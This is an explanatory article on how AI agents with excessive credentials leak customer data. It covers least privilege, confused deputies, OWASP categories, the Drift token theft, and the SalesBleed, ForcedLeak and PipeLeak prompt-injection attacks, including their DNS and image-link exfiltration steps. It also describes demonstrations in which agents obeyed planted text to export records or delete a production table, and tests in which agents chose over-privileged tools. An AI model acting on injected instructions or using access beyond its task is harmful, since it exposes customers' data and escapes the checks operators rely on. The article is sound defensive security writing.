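# How AI agents with too much access can expose customer data

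## What an agent data incident is

An agent data incident happens when an AI agent, using access its operator gave it, exposes customer data to someone who has no right to it. Companies now connect agents to customer databases, support desks and sales systems to look up orders, update accounts and draft replies. These systems are new, but the ideas that explain how they fail come mostly from computer security research of the 1970s and 1980s.

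### How an agent reaches a customer record

*Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to reach a goal. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent works. A user states a task in ordinary language, and the model completes it by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function, such as a database query or an email sender. The model only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call, ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. For example, if a user asked an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary, the agent would search the emails, retrieve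 several of them and write the summary to a file.

Most tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system that the caller has permission to act. A credential's scope is the set of actions and data it allows. A database checks the credential on each query, but it usually doesn't check the reason for the query.

In an invented example, a retailer's support agent handles 400 tickets a day. When a customer writes that a parcel has not arrived, the agent reads the ticket, looks the customer up in the CRM (the customer relationship management system, a database of customers and sales contacts), checks the parcel's status with a second tool and writes an answer. A customer record here is everything the retailer holds about one customer: name, address, phone number, orders, payments and any staff notes. The agent needs one such record per ticket, but the lookup tool's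 credential gives it access to 2,000,000. All of these are the agent's reachable records, whether or not it ever reads them. An agent is over-provisioned when its credentials give it access to more data or actions than its task needs. This one can reach 5,000 times as many records as it needs for a full day's work.

Three terms describe what can happen to the data:

- Unauthorized access means that a person or program reads a record without a right to do so.
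- Exposure means that customer data becomes readable by someone not entitled to it.
- Exfiltration means that customer data leaves the organization's systems without authorization.

An agent can expose customer data, send it outside the company, or do both. If a retailer's agent pastes a customer's home address into a chat channel open to all staff, it has exposed the address, but the address has not left the company. If the agent uploads an export of customer records to an outside file service behind a private link, the records have left the company, even if no outsider has the link yet. If it sends one customer's order history to another customer, it has done both.

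Unauthorized access is the hardest of the three to recognize. When the agent opens a record that the ticket does not call for, the database logs a valid query under a valid credential. The system permitted the access although the task did not justify it, so a log of refused logins will not show it.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the permissions that its job requires. For conventional software, a developer can decide in advance what those are. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a phone app, which performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions at installation and an analyst can check the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to analyze, because it is given its job in ordinary language.

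Their example is an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where developers track their work. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no other access to the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. A least-privilege policy therefore can't be written until someone has stated the task. The retailer's agent should have access to one customer record, but the record changes with each ticket, so nobody can specify it when the agent is set up. Companies issue broad credentials partly to avoid this problem.

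A broad credential gives an agent what security researchers call ambient authority. A program with ambient authority only has to name an object and an operation to carry out a permitted action. The permission comes from the program's identity, not from anything in the request. The retailer's agent can request a customer's record by account number and receive it because the agent's account is allowed to read every customer's record. The account number is no evidence that the ticket came from that customer.

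In 1988, Norman Hardy described a failure of this kind at a commercial timesharing service, where many customers shared one computer. The service offered a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept statistics on its own use there. The same directory held the service's billing file. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the compiler overwrote the billing data.

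Hardy called this a confused deputy, meaning a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The compiler ran as written, and nobody broke in or stole a password. It used its own permission on the file the user named, and no step checked whether the user had that permission too.

An agent is a more exposed deputy than the compiler was. The compiler took a file name from the user at one fixed point, while an agent can take names and instructions from anything it reads, including tickets, attachments, web pages and the documentation of its own tools. Users want much of this behavior. For example, Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarizing one issue, finds that it depends on another and summarizes both. Prompt injection exploits the same ability. An attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows that text as an instruction.

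Relying on the model to make the missing comparison is also weak protection, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. In the paper's hypothetical example, a check that refuses correctly 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can exploit that by trying repeatedly. The same is true of any failure rate above zero.

### The four parts of an incident

The agent data incidents that matter here combine four conditions:

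1. Access beyond the task. The agent's credentials reach records that the current task does not need.
2. A trigger. Planted text redirects the agent, or the wrong person asks it for data, or the agent oversteps in the course of its own work.
3. A path. The data reaches someone not entitled to it, through an outbound channel such as an email, a link or an image address, or through a reply or a shared internal space.
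4. No check that stops it. Neither software nor a person blocks the reading or the sending in time.

Removing any one of the conditions changes the outcome. If planted text leads the retailer's agent to collect thousands of records but the agent can't send them anywhere or show them to anyone, the result is unauthorized access without exposure. If a person reviews each outgoing message and catches the attachment, the incident is a near miss.

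Unlike the others, the first condition, excess access, affects how large an incident is more than whether one happens. An agent limited to one customer's record can still send that record to the wrong address. This is a data breach, and a serious one for that customer, but human clerks make this kind of mistake too. When an agent has excess access, the same mistake could expose the whole database.

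The scheme fits at least one documented attack well. Christodorescu and colleagues collected eleven case studies, including the exfiltration of data through Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. They class this attack as violating least privilege, secure information flow (control over where data may travel) and complete mediation (the rule that a system must check every request against its policy). These violations correspond to the first, third and fourth conditions.

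### How existing schemes classify it

The nearest established name is Excessive Agency. It comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions to follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model malfunction. The trigger can be an injected instruction, or a plain error by a badly performing model. OWASP names three root causes:

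| Root cause | Meaning | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The tool can do more than the task needs | A tool chosen for reading documents can also change and delete them |
| Excessive permissions | The account behind the tool reaches too much | A tool for one user's documents logs in with an account that opens everyone's |
| Excessive autonomy | Nobody confirms a high-impact action | A tool deletes a user's documents without asking |

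The retailer's lookup tool has the fault in the second row. OWASP also describes a case with all three causes. A personal assistant summarizes a user's email using a tool that can both read and send messages. A malicious incoming email causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. A tool that could only read mail, a read-only credential, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message would have prevented this.

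However, Excessive Agency is a weakness that exists from the day the company connects the agent, often with no visible effect, while an incident is an event. Excessive Agency also covers harms other than leaked records, such as deleted files.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's ranking, with the same three causes. According to OWASP (2026), the new edition tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, said Excessive Agency was the risk where expert opinion and incident data matched most clearly. His company has a commercial interest in that finding, and the ranking still depends partly on judgment. Prompt injection kept first place, although incident counts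 alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP argues that security teams work hard to stop injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners had overestimated the threat.

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which deals specifically with agents and drew on input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes the entries, three of which bear directly on customer data. Agent Goal Hijack covers malicious content that changes what an agent is trying to do. Tool Misuse and Exploitation covers harmful use of legitimate tools, with over-privilege among the causes. Identity and Privilege Abuse covers agents that reuse, escalate or leak access they have inherited. A single incident at the retailer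 could fall under all three if a planted ticket redirected the agent, the agent misused its lookup tool and the tool ran on an inherited credential. Counts by category may therefore include the same incident more than once.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that classifies AI events in the news as incidents, which have caused harm, or hazards, which could plausibly cause it later. By these definitions, the retailer's credential is a hazard today and becomes part of an incident when the first record reaches a stranger. The distinction is useful, but the monitor's labels need to be read with care. One OECD entry, *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks*, groups agents misled by prompt injection with agents that attack other organizations' systems, and labels them all as one incident. An AI system generated the entry's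 explanation, and the OECD states that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

### When the agent is the intruder's tool

A company that loses data because its own agent had too much access has a different problem from a company that an outsider attacks with an agent. News reports often use the same words for both. On present evidence, two cases from late 2026 were attacks by outsiders using agents.

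On September 14, 2026, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) announced the first breach notification it had received in which an AI agent reportedly carried out the attack. According to the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent searched generic files for weaknesses and logged in. It then looked for flaws in the application on its own, found one, and was able to alter personal data and access invoices. The AEPD cautioned that this account came from the affected organization and still needed analysis, and that one notification could not establish a trend. It also said that the use of a particular model did not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider, or had designed the tool for malicious purposes. Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque* (2026) adds that a person chose the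 target and started the tool, and that Spain may have had such attacks before this first notification.

The Canadian case is less clear. On November 17, 2026, an intruder entered an internal system at the telecommunications company Bell Canada. Hudes (2026), in *Bell investigating agentic cyberattack that exposed customer information last week*, reports that the data may have included names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and the date and amount of customers' last payments. Bell said that the intruder had not accessed card or banking information. It did not say how many customers the breach affected, according to Global News' *Some Bell customers’ information accessed in cybersecurity incident*. A spokesperson blamed an "agentic threat actor", but Bell did not explain the phrase. NetNewsLedger's *Bell says intruder stole business customer data in Nov. 17 cyberattack* (2026) notes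 that the company has not said what role AI played, if any, and that the term alone does not establish that an autonomous system carried out the intrusion.

Neither account mentions an agent that the victim had deployed, so neither case meets the four-part definition. Some cases are harder to classify. According to La Región's *Primer ataque notificado de una IA* (2026), the Spanish agency also warned that an agent that obtains an account, key or token with excessive permissions can work at machine speed and reach several services before the organization notices. An intruder who steals the credential of the retailer's support agent gains access to the same 2,000,000 records. The two groups differ in whether the company's own agent read or sent the data.

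### How many records one incident can cost

A simple bound links the size of an incident to the things a company can control:

records lost ≤ min(N, r × t)

An agent cannot lose more than N records, where N is the number it can reach. It also cannot lose more than r × t records, where r is the highest rate at which records can leave, in records per second, and t is the number of seconds from the first loss until the agent is stopped. The limit is the smaller of N and r × t.

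With N at 2,000,000 and r at 100 records a second, the retailer's whole database leaks in 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours. The table shows the limit for the same agent under different conditions.

| Condition | N | r | t | Most records lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls, unnoticed for a day | 2,000,000 | 100 per second | 24 hours | 2,000,000 |
| Stopped after ten minutes | 2,000,000 | 100 per second | 10 minutes | 60,000 |
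| Lookups capped at one a minute | 2,000,000 | 1 per minute | 24 hours | 1,440 |
| Credential limited to each ticket's customer | 400 over the day | 100 per second | 24 hours | 400 |

The cap of one lookup a minute would still let the agent finish its 400 tickets if they arrived evenly through the day, though customers would wait at busy times. OWASP lists rate limiting among the measures that reduce the damage from Excessive Agency but do not prevent it, because a slower leak leaves more time to detect it through monitoring.

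The formula depends on accurate inputs. The rate r is the slower of the agent's reading and sending speeds, and 100 records a second is an assumption that a bulk export could easily exceed. If the agent makes an entire table public in one step, r × t no longer applies and the limit is N. The time t runs until the agent stops, which may be well after someone first sees an alert. N has to include every record that comes within the agent's reach during the whole period, which is why the last row shows 400 and not 1. The bound also ignores how sensitive the records are, so a list of postal addresses and an equally long list of medical purchases get the same result.

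## How agents come to hold more access than their work needs

N, the number of records an agent can reach, limits the size of an incident. A company sets N when it connects the agent to its systems, often without anyone choosing a number. Excess access can come from an employee's login, a shared account, a consent screen, a platform's default settings or an add-on. It persists when nobody withdraws it or reviews the agent.

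### Measuring the excess

The excess ratio compares what an agent can reach with what its work calls for:

excess ratio = reachable records ÷ records the work needs in a given period

For the retailer's support agent, with its 2,000,000 reachable records, the result depends heavily on the period:

| Period | Records needed | Excess ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| One day | 400 | 5,000 |
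| One year | 146,000 | about 14 |

The yearly figure assumes that the agent works every day and that no customer writes twice. The agent's credential opens all 2,000,000 records during every ticket, although the agent never needs them all at once. A manager who thinks in years may find this access reasonable, since any customer might write in eventually.

The ratio does not measure harm. A shop with 800 customers and 400 tickets a day has a daily ratio of only 2, but it could lose every record it holds. The ratio also does not account for what the agent can do with a record, so it is the same for a read-only credential as for one that can also delete records.

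### An employee's full rights

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use an employee's login or a token issued in that employee's name. This is called delegated access, and it lets the agent act for the employee and do no more than the employee could. However, most people hold access rights they rarely use, and the agent receives those too.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where developers store code. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents find and call tools. If the user signs in with a "classic" GitHub token with the "repo" scope, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. To summarize one repository's open issues, the agent needs only two read-only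 tools, and only in that repository.

The token covers more tools and more repositories than the task needs, and the two excesses multiply. In the worked example, the user has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. Forty tools across 50 repositories make 2,000 combinations, and the task needs two, so the token allows about 1,000 times as many combinations as necessary. This figure is rough because not every tool acts on a repository.

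GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which the user can restrict to reading a single repository. According to Parkinson and colleagues, such a token would have prevented a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish private code. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve a different repository.

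If a sales manager at the retailer can open every account in her region, an agent that uses her CRM login to draft one follow-up email can open them all too. She would never have time to read them all, but the agent can request them in bulk.

### A shared service account

A service account belongs to software rather than a person. Companies create them so that automated jobs keep running when an employee leaves. The retailer's lookup tool signs in with one.

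Suppose the retailer first set up this account for a script that prints shipping labels. Later the fraud team used it to read payments, and the marketing team used it to export the customer list. The account now has to allow everything these jobs need, so an agent that signs in with it gets all of that access. The retailer can't easily reduce the access, because doing so could break the other jobs.

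Migdal (2026) points out in *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* that a service account doesn't show whether a human, a script or a language model is calling. Migdal wrote the article for Eve Security, a vendor of agent security software, but the point applies to any shared login. Delegated access at least limits an agent to one person's rights. A shared service account removes that limit, so a junior employee could ask the agent about records she couldn't open herself.

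### Consent to a broad OAuth scope

OAuth is a standard that lets one application act in another without learning the user's password. The application requests a list of permissions, called scopes, a user or administrator approves them, and the application receives a token. It may also receive a refresh token, which lets it get new tokens later without another approval. A single approval can therefore create standing access, which stays valid between tasks.

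People often approve what software asks for. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This is only indirect evidence about consent to broad scopes, because the prompts were not OAuth consent screens and many of the requests may have deserved approval.

The 2025 Salesloft Drift breach shows how much access such tokens can give. Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, a widely used CRM. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from several repositories. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to its customers' systems.

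*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used these tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce from August 8 to at least August 18. The intruder queried data on customer accounts, support cases, users and sales opportunities, and also used tokens for a separate email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on August 20. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

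Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the intruder logged in to its Salesforce system on August 12 with the stolen credential and, one second later, requested a list of every type of data there. Over the next two days, the intruder counted accounts, contacts and users and looked up the limits on automated requests. On August 17, the intruder used a single bulk job to copy the text of the company's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds.

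The cases contained customers' contact details and their correspondence with support staff. Some customers had pasted secrets into their messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens, which let software use its services, in the stolen text. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. Larsen and colleagues believe the intruder mainly wanted such credentials, which could give access to other systems. When customers have typed passwords into their tickets, a token that can read those tickets can therefore expose more than the records it reaches.

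Other victims lost similar data. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the intruder obtained names, job titles, email addresses, phone numbers, licensing information and support case text from the security company Zscaler. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, lost business contact information and internal case details.

A chatbot that takes messages from website visitors might need to create a case or look up a contact, but it has little reason to read every customer's support correspondence. Sophos (2025), a security company, used the Drift chatbot without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and said this significantly reduced the risk to its customers' data.

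The intruder's own software presented the tokens to Salesforce, which accepted them because they were valid. This didn't require any agent to misbehave or anyone to trick Drift's language model, so a model that resisted every manipulation would have made no difference. Larsen and colleagues also state that the problem did not come from a flaw in the core Salesforce platform. The breach was a theft by an outsider, not an agent data incident in the four-part sense, but the scope of the agent's credentials determined how much the thief could take.

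### A platform's default settings

Sometimes an agent gets its access from the platform's defaults rather than from the company running it. When a customer deployed an agent on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI agents, it ran under a Google-managed account called a "service agent". *Double Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, reports that this account had excessive permissions by default.

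The researchers deployed their own agent with a tool designed to reveal the account's credentials, then used those credentials outside the agent. The default permissions let them list and read everything in the Google Cloud storage of the customer's project, regardless of the agent's task. If the retailer kept exports of its customer database in the same project, an agent built to answer questions about opening hours could have reached them.

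The credentials also gave access to some of Google's own restricted software repositories. The agent's environment had OAuth scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit these scopes. The scopes alone did not give access to anyone's mail, because the agent also needed a separate permission for Workspace data. Google did not grant that permission by default, and Unit 42 calls this requirement an effective security boundary.

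Google responded by revising its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources. It recommended that customers replace the default account with one of their own and give that account only the permissions the agent needs. Google also changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Its security team confirmed that other controls prevent the service agent from altering Google's production software. Unit 42 does not list reduced default permissions among these changes.

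XM Cyber, a security company, found separate weaknesses in Vertex AI that could let an attacker with minimal permissions take over highly privileged service agents. Google replied that the services were "working as intended". Both findings come from researchers' tests, and neither shows that an attacker has stolen customer data this way. The Unit 42 attack also required a malicious or compromised agent inside the project. But a default setting affects every customer who doesn't change it, including those who don't know the account exists.

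### Skills and connectors that bring credentials

Skills and connectors can each give an agent more access than the company meant to grant. A skill is a package of instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent, such as reading a calendar. A connector links the agent to an outside service. Many skills run on the user's machine with all the rights of the program that hosts the agent, so they can read credentials stored there. Some also contain a credential that the developer left in the code.

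Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied how often skills expose credentials. They took a snapshot of 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace, and drew a random sample of 17,022. They then narrowed the sample in three steps:

1. They searched the instructions and code for terms and formats associated with credentials, and checked whether the skill handled them in a risky way, such as sending them over a network or printing them. This left 3,156 skills.
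2. They ran each of these in an isolated environment with mock credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a planted instruction in the material it read. The researchers kept a skill if signs of a leak appeared in at least two ordinary runs or one run with the planted instruction. This left 1,427.
3. Three of the researchers compared what each skill did with what its documentation described. They judged 907 skills harmless, mostly because the skill had to send the credential to do its stated job.

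The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 security issues. The researchers attributed 437 of these skills to careless development and 83 to malicious intent.

Debug logging was by far the most common fault. Developers often add lines that print a program's internal values while they test it, and sometimes forget to remove them. In an ordinary program the output appears on the developer's screen or in a log file, but an agent framework, the software that runs the model and its tools, adds it to the model's input. The model can then repeat a printed password to anyone who asks for it. One skill for Google Workspace, for example, printed both its access token and its refresh token.

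This fault accounted for 1,007 issues, or 73.5% of the 1,371 that came from carelessness. It made up 59% of all 1,708 issues, including those in malicious skills.

Chen and colleagues also report that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials during normal execution. Their breakdown suggests the problem is less alarming than that, because 237 skills leaked reliably only when the material they read contained a planted instruction. This is still a realistic danger for an agent that reads customers' emails, but those skills don't leak every time someone uses them.

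Another 249 issues, in 107 skills, were credentials written directly into the code or its documentation. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted development in the project's history. The researchers suggest that coding assistants spread this practice, but it is impossible to tell without the same figure for skills without this problem.

The 3.1% may be an undercount. The detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a credential from one variable to another, and each test run was limited to two minutes. All the skills came from one marketplace, so the rate may differ elsewhere. The study counted leaked credentials, which doesn't show how many customers were exposed, since a leaked key to the retailer's CRM could expose 2,000,000 customers and a key to a weather service would expose none.

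### Access that nobody withdraws or reviews

Companies often test an agent on real data before deciding whether to keep it. Suppose the retailer tries out a second support agent for a month and gives it a token for the customer database. When the trial ends, the staff move on to other work and the token remains valid. The agent now needs no records but can still reach 2,000,000, so its excess ratio has no upper limit.

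Secureworks, a security company that Sophos owns, was one Drift customer that did withdraw the tool's access. Sophos says Secureworks shut down its Drift system and all the associated integrations in April 2025, about four months before the intruder began using the stolen tokens.

Deleting a credential from a skill's code leaves the access in place, so the developer also has to cancel the credential at the service that issued it. After developers deleted the credentials they had written into their skills, Chen and colleagues found the same credentials in more than 50 independent copies of the code.

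Some agents also start work without a security review. An employee who can create a token can often connect an agent without asking anyone, and each add-on may look too minor to check. Migdal describes a demonstration in which a developer asked a coding agent to do the work in a ticket. The agent had a database connector and a small skill for handling tickets. The skill contained an instruction to delete a table of insurance claims from a production database, and the agent followed it.

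A reviewer might separately approve an agent's access to tickets, skills and a database because each is routine, and miss that together they let text in a skill file control the database. Eve Security staged the demonstration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. The agent destroyed data rather than exposing it, but an unreviewed skill could also direct an agent to copy customer records.

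### Why teams grant too much

One practical reason teams grant broad access is that an agent's tasks are not known in advance and can change halfway through. A customer may write to the retailer about a late parcel, then ask for a refund, and finally correct her address. The agent needs permission to read delivery data, then to read payment data, and finally to change her record. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing the agent's context, the text it is working from, and resetting its permissions whenever the task changes. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned so far.

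Narrow permissions also cause failures that people notice at once. If the retailer's agent can't open a payment record, a customer waits and someone complains. Access to every payment record causes no visible problem until there is an incident, so the team that sets up the agent gets almost no feedback that it has granted too much.

The company could start with narrow access and have a person approve each extension, but the approvals take time. If each of the retailer's 400 daily tickets needed one 30-second approval, staff would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes a day on approvals. Parkinson and colleagues expect users in that position to approve broad increases in access just to get on with their work.

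The third reason is that companies built their access systems for people and conventional software. Roles change slowly, and administrators review them periodically, if at all. Excess access was common long before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs for software projects) had more privileges than they needed. Most people and programs with excess rights never use them, so companies have had little reason to remove them. But an agent might use its excess rights at any time if its plan or something it reads leads it to.

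Agents also don't reliably choose the narrower option themselves. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a less privileged one would have been enough. They argue that one cause is that the part of the agent that plans its actions usually lacks information about how much access each option requires and how much the agent already has.

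## How planted text turns an agent into a route for stealing records

An agent's excess access does no harm until something leads the agent to use it. An outsider can cause this without logging in by putting text where the agent will read it, such as in a record, an email or a web page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the text doesn't arrive in the user's own message. The employee who starts the agent is usually honest, and the agent's credentials may allow every query it makes.

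### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model reads the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and everything the tools return as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) warns that this lets an attacker steal data through an agent. He writes that models can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from, because "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" (quoted in ArnoldIT, *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks*, 2025).

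The sequence contains markers that show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the developer's instructions more weight than the text of a web page. But this training only makes the model more likely to prioritize those instructions, and no separate software enforces the priority.

Databases once had a similar weakness. Early web applications built database commands by joining the developer's words to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type part of a command and the database would run it. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text. Today's language models generally have no separate input that keeps them from following the text in it as instructions.

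It would also be hard to say what should go into one. Suppose a customer writes to the retailer, "Please send the replacement to my office instead." The support agent receives this as data from a tool, but it should still carry out the request. An agent that ignored every instruction in a ticket would be useless for support work. The agent has to judge which requests this customer is entitled to make, and the ticket may not contain the facts it needs to do that.

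Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, has a safeguard meant to make the model treat tool results as data rather than instructions. According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, researchers at the agent security company Zenity got around it in 2025 by hiding instructions inside Salesforce records. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the specific issue on July 11, 2025, and called prompt injection a complex and evolving area.

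### The three conditions for theft

Willison named three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker can influence.
- The agent can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data.

The retailer's support agent reads customer records, accepts tickets from anyone, and writes replies. If it could read only tickets from the retailer's own staff, an outsider would have no easy way to plant text.

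None of the three properties is a fault by itself. A support agent needs to read customer records and customers' messages to do its job, so a company can't always remove one of the properties. Excessive access mainly increases how much can be stolen, and a theft can happen without it.

Companies most easily overlook the third condition, a way to send data out. In many products, an agent with no email tool can still do this by displaying an image or a link in its reply, which leads other software to contact an outside server.

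### SalesBleed from the web form to the leak

Zenity disclosed an attack on Agentforce on September 24, 2026, and named it SalesBleed. It was a "zero-click" attack, which means that the victim didn't have to click on anything. It needed no stolen password either. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, and Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, describe the stages:

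1. The attacker fills in a public web form. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put such a form on its website and turns each submission into a lead, a record of a possible customer.
2. The lead waits in the CRM. It looks like any other record and can go unnoticed for a long time.
3. An employee asks Agentforce to process the new lead, which is ordinary sales work. The agent reads the planted text as part of its task.
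4. The agent queries other records. It can reach whatever the employee is allowed to see, and the query is valid.
5. The agent puts the results into the address of an image and includes the image in its reply. The employee's browser tries to load it, and the data leaves.

The last step used the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of server names. Before a browser can load an image, it has to look up the server that holds it. That lookup can reach a name server controlled by the domain's owner. If part of the server's name is customer data, the lookup delivers the data to that owner, even if the image doesn't exist.

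Salesforce had a control for this, Trusted URLs, meant to block images and links to domains the company has not approved. Antipov reports that it mishandled some domain endings and character sequences. He also reports that Agentforce could show the employee a notice that security policy had blocked the content, even though the request had already gone out. An employee who saw that notice would reasonably think the control had worked and see no reason to report anything.

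In the demonstration, Zenity's researchers extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. According to the Zenity report that Poireault quotes, they could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. The agent was a confused deputy because it used the employee's permission to act for a stranger who had filled in a form.

A lookup can carry little data because a domain name can hold at most 253 characters. If one customer's name, email address and deal size take up 60 characters, a single lookup can carry the details of at most four customers. Copying the retailer's 2,000,000 records would take 500,000 lookups, which someone might notice, but copying the details of the 50 largest customers would take only 13. A full web address can hold more, but the request must reach the attacker's server.

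SalesBleed had two other parts, both involving Slack, the workplace chat service. Slack automatically fetches links in messages to show previews. The researchers had the agent produce a link containing customer data, and Slack sent that data to their server as soon as the link appeared. The agent could also reply in Slack discussions without approval and without clearly showing who had prompted the message, so an outsider could use it to send deceptive messages to staff.

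The planted lead also stayed in place, so one submission could give the attacker another attempt each time an employee asked about it.

Zenity reported the problems to Salesforce on June 1. By Zenity's timeline, as Antipov relays it, the researchers confirmed the fix for the Trusted URLs bypass on August 19, 79 days after the report. On August 20 they verified that Slack messages now correctly showed who had started them, and by September 21 they had confirmed that the whole attack chain was closed. Risky actions in Slack now need the user's confirmation by default.

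Salesforce said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. Most of the steps in an attack would look normal in a log, but a company can check its own system by searching the table of leads for the planted text, which would still be there unless someone had deleted it.

### Earlier attacks of the same kind

A year before SalesBleed, Zenity attacked an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the researchers built a replica of a customer service agent used by the consulting firm McKinsey and connected it to a Salesforce sandbox, a copy of the CRM made for testing. The agent disclosed its private knowledge and internal tools, then output complete customer records without human review. The researchers presented the results at the DEF CON security conference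 in 2025. Zenity's own account, *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025), describes how the data left by email.

Microsoft confirmed that this injection no longer works. The agent was a replica and the records came from a test system, so McKinsey lost nothing. The demonstration still showed that an ordinary setup (an agent that takes messages from the public, with a CRM connection and an email tool) was enough to leak full records.

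The attack most similar to SalesBleed is ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma reported to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. The Hacker News gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. Like SalesBleed, it entered through the Web-to-Lead form and needed an employee to ask the agent about the lead, but the data left by a different route. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce's list of trusted addresses still contained a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could register that domain, and the filter would then let the agent send data there.

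Salesforce had patched ForcedLeak by September 8, 2025, and Noma published its findings on September 25 (Apostol, 2025, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*). The patches stopped Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses, a control that SalesBleed evaded a year later. Strangers could still write text that the agent would read, and the agent could still query the same records, so the next researchers only needed to find another way to send the data out.

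Capsule Security, another security company, found a vulnerability in the meantime and called it PipeLeak. In its demonstration, published in April 2026, text from a public lead form led the agent to fetch leads in bulk and email them out. Claw Times reports that Capsule found no limit on the volume. According to longform.social, Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the email route "configuration-specific", because customers could have switched on human confirmation. Salesforce later said that it had fixed the scenario and that email actions now required confirmation by default.

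Customers could have prevented the PipeLeak theft with an existing setting, but those most at risk had never looked at it and were protected only if the default protected them. Salesforce had been changing such defaults since at least August 25, 2025, when its *Security Advisories* announced new confirmation settings to protect against prompt injection. These covered actions such as adding a case comment, creating a case and cancelling an order. The Slack reply in SalesBleed needed the same change a year later.

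All these cases were demonstrations by companies that sell security products. They are good evidence that the attacks worked on the systems tested, and the affected vendors' fixes support that, but they don't show how often criminals use the method. An OECD monitor entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), classifies Capsule's findings as an incident because someone exploited the flaws in practice, but the exploitation it describes was the researchers' own.

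### Agents that recruit other agents

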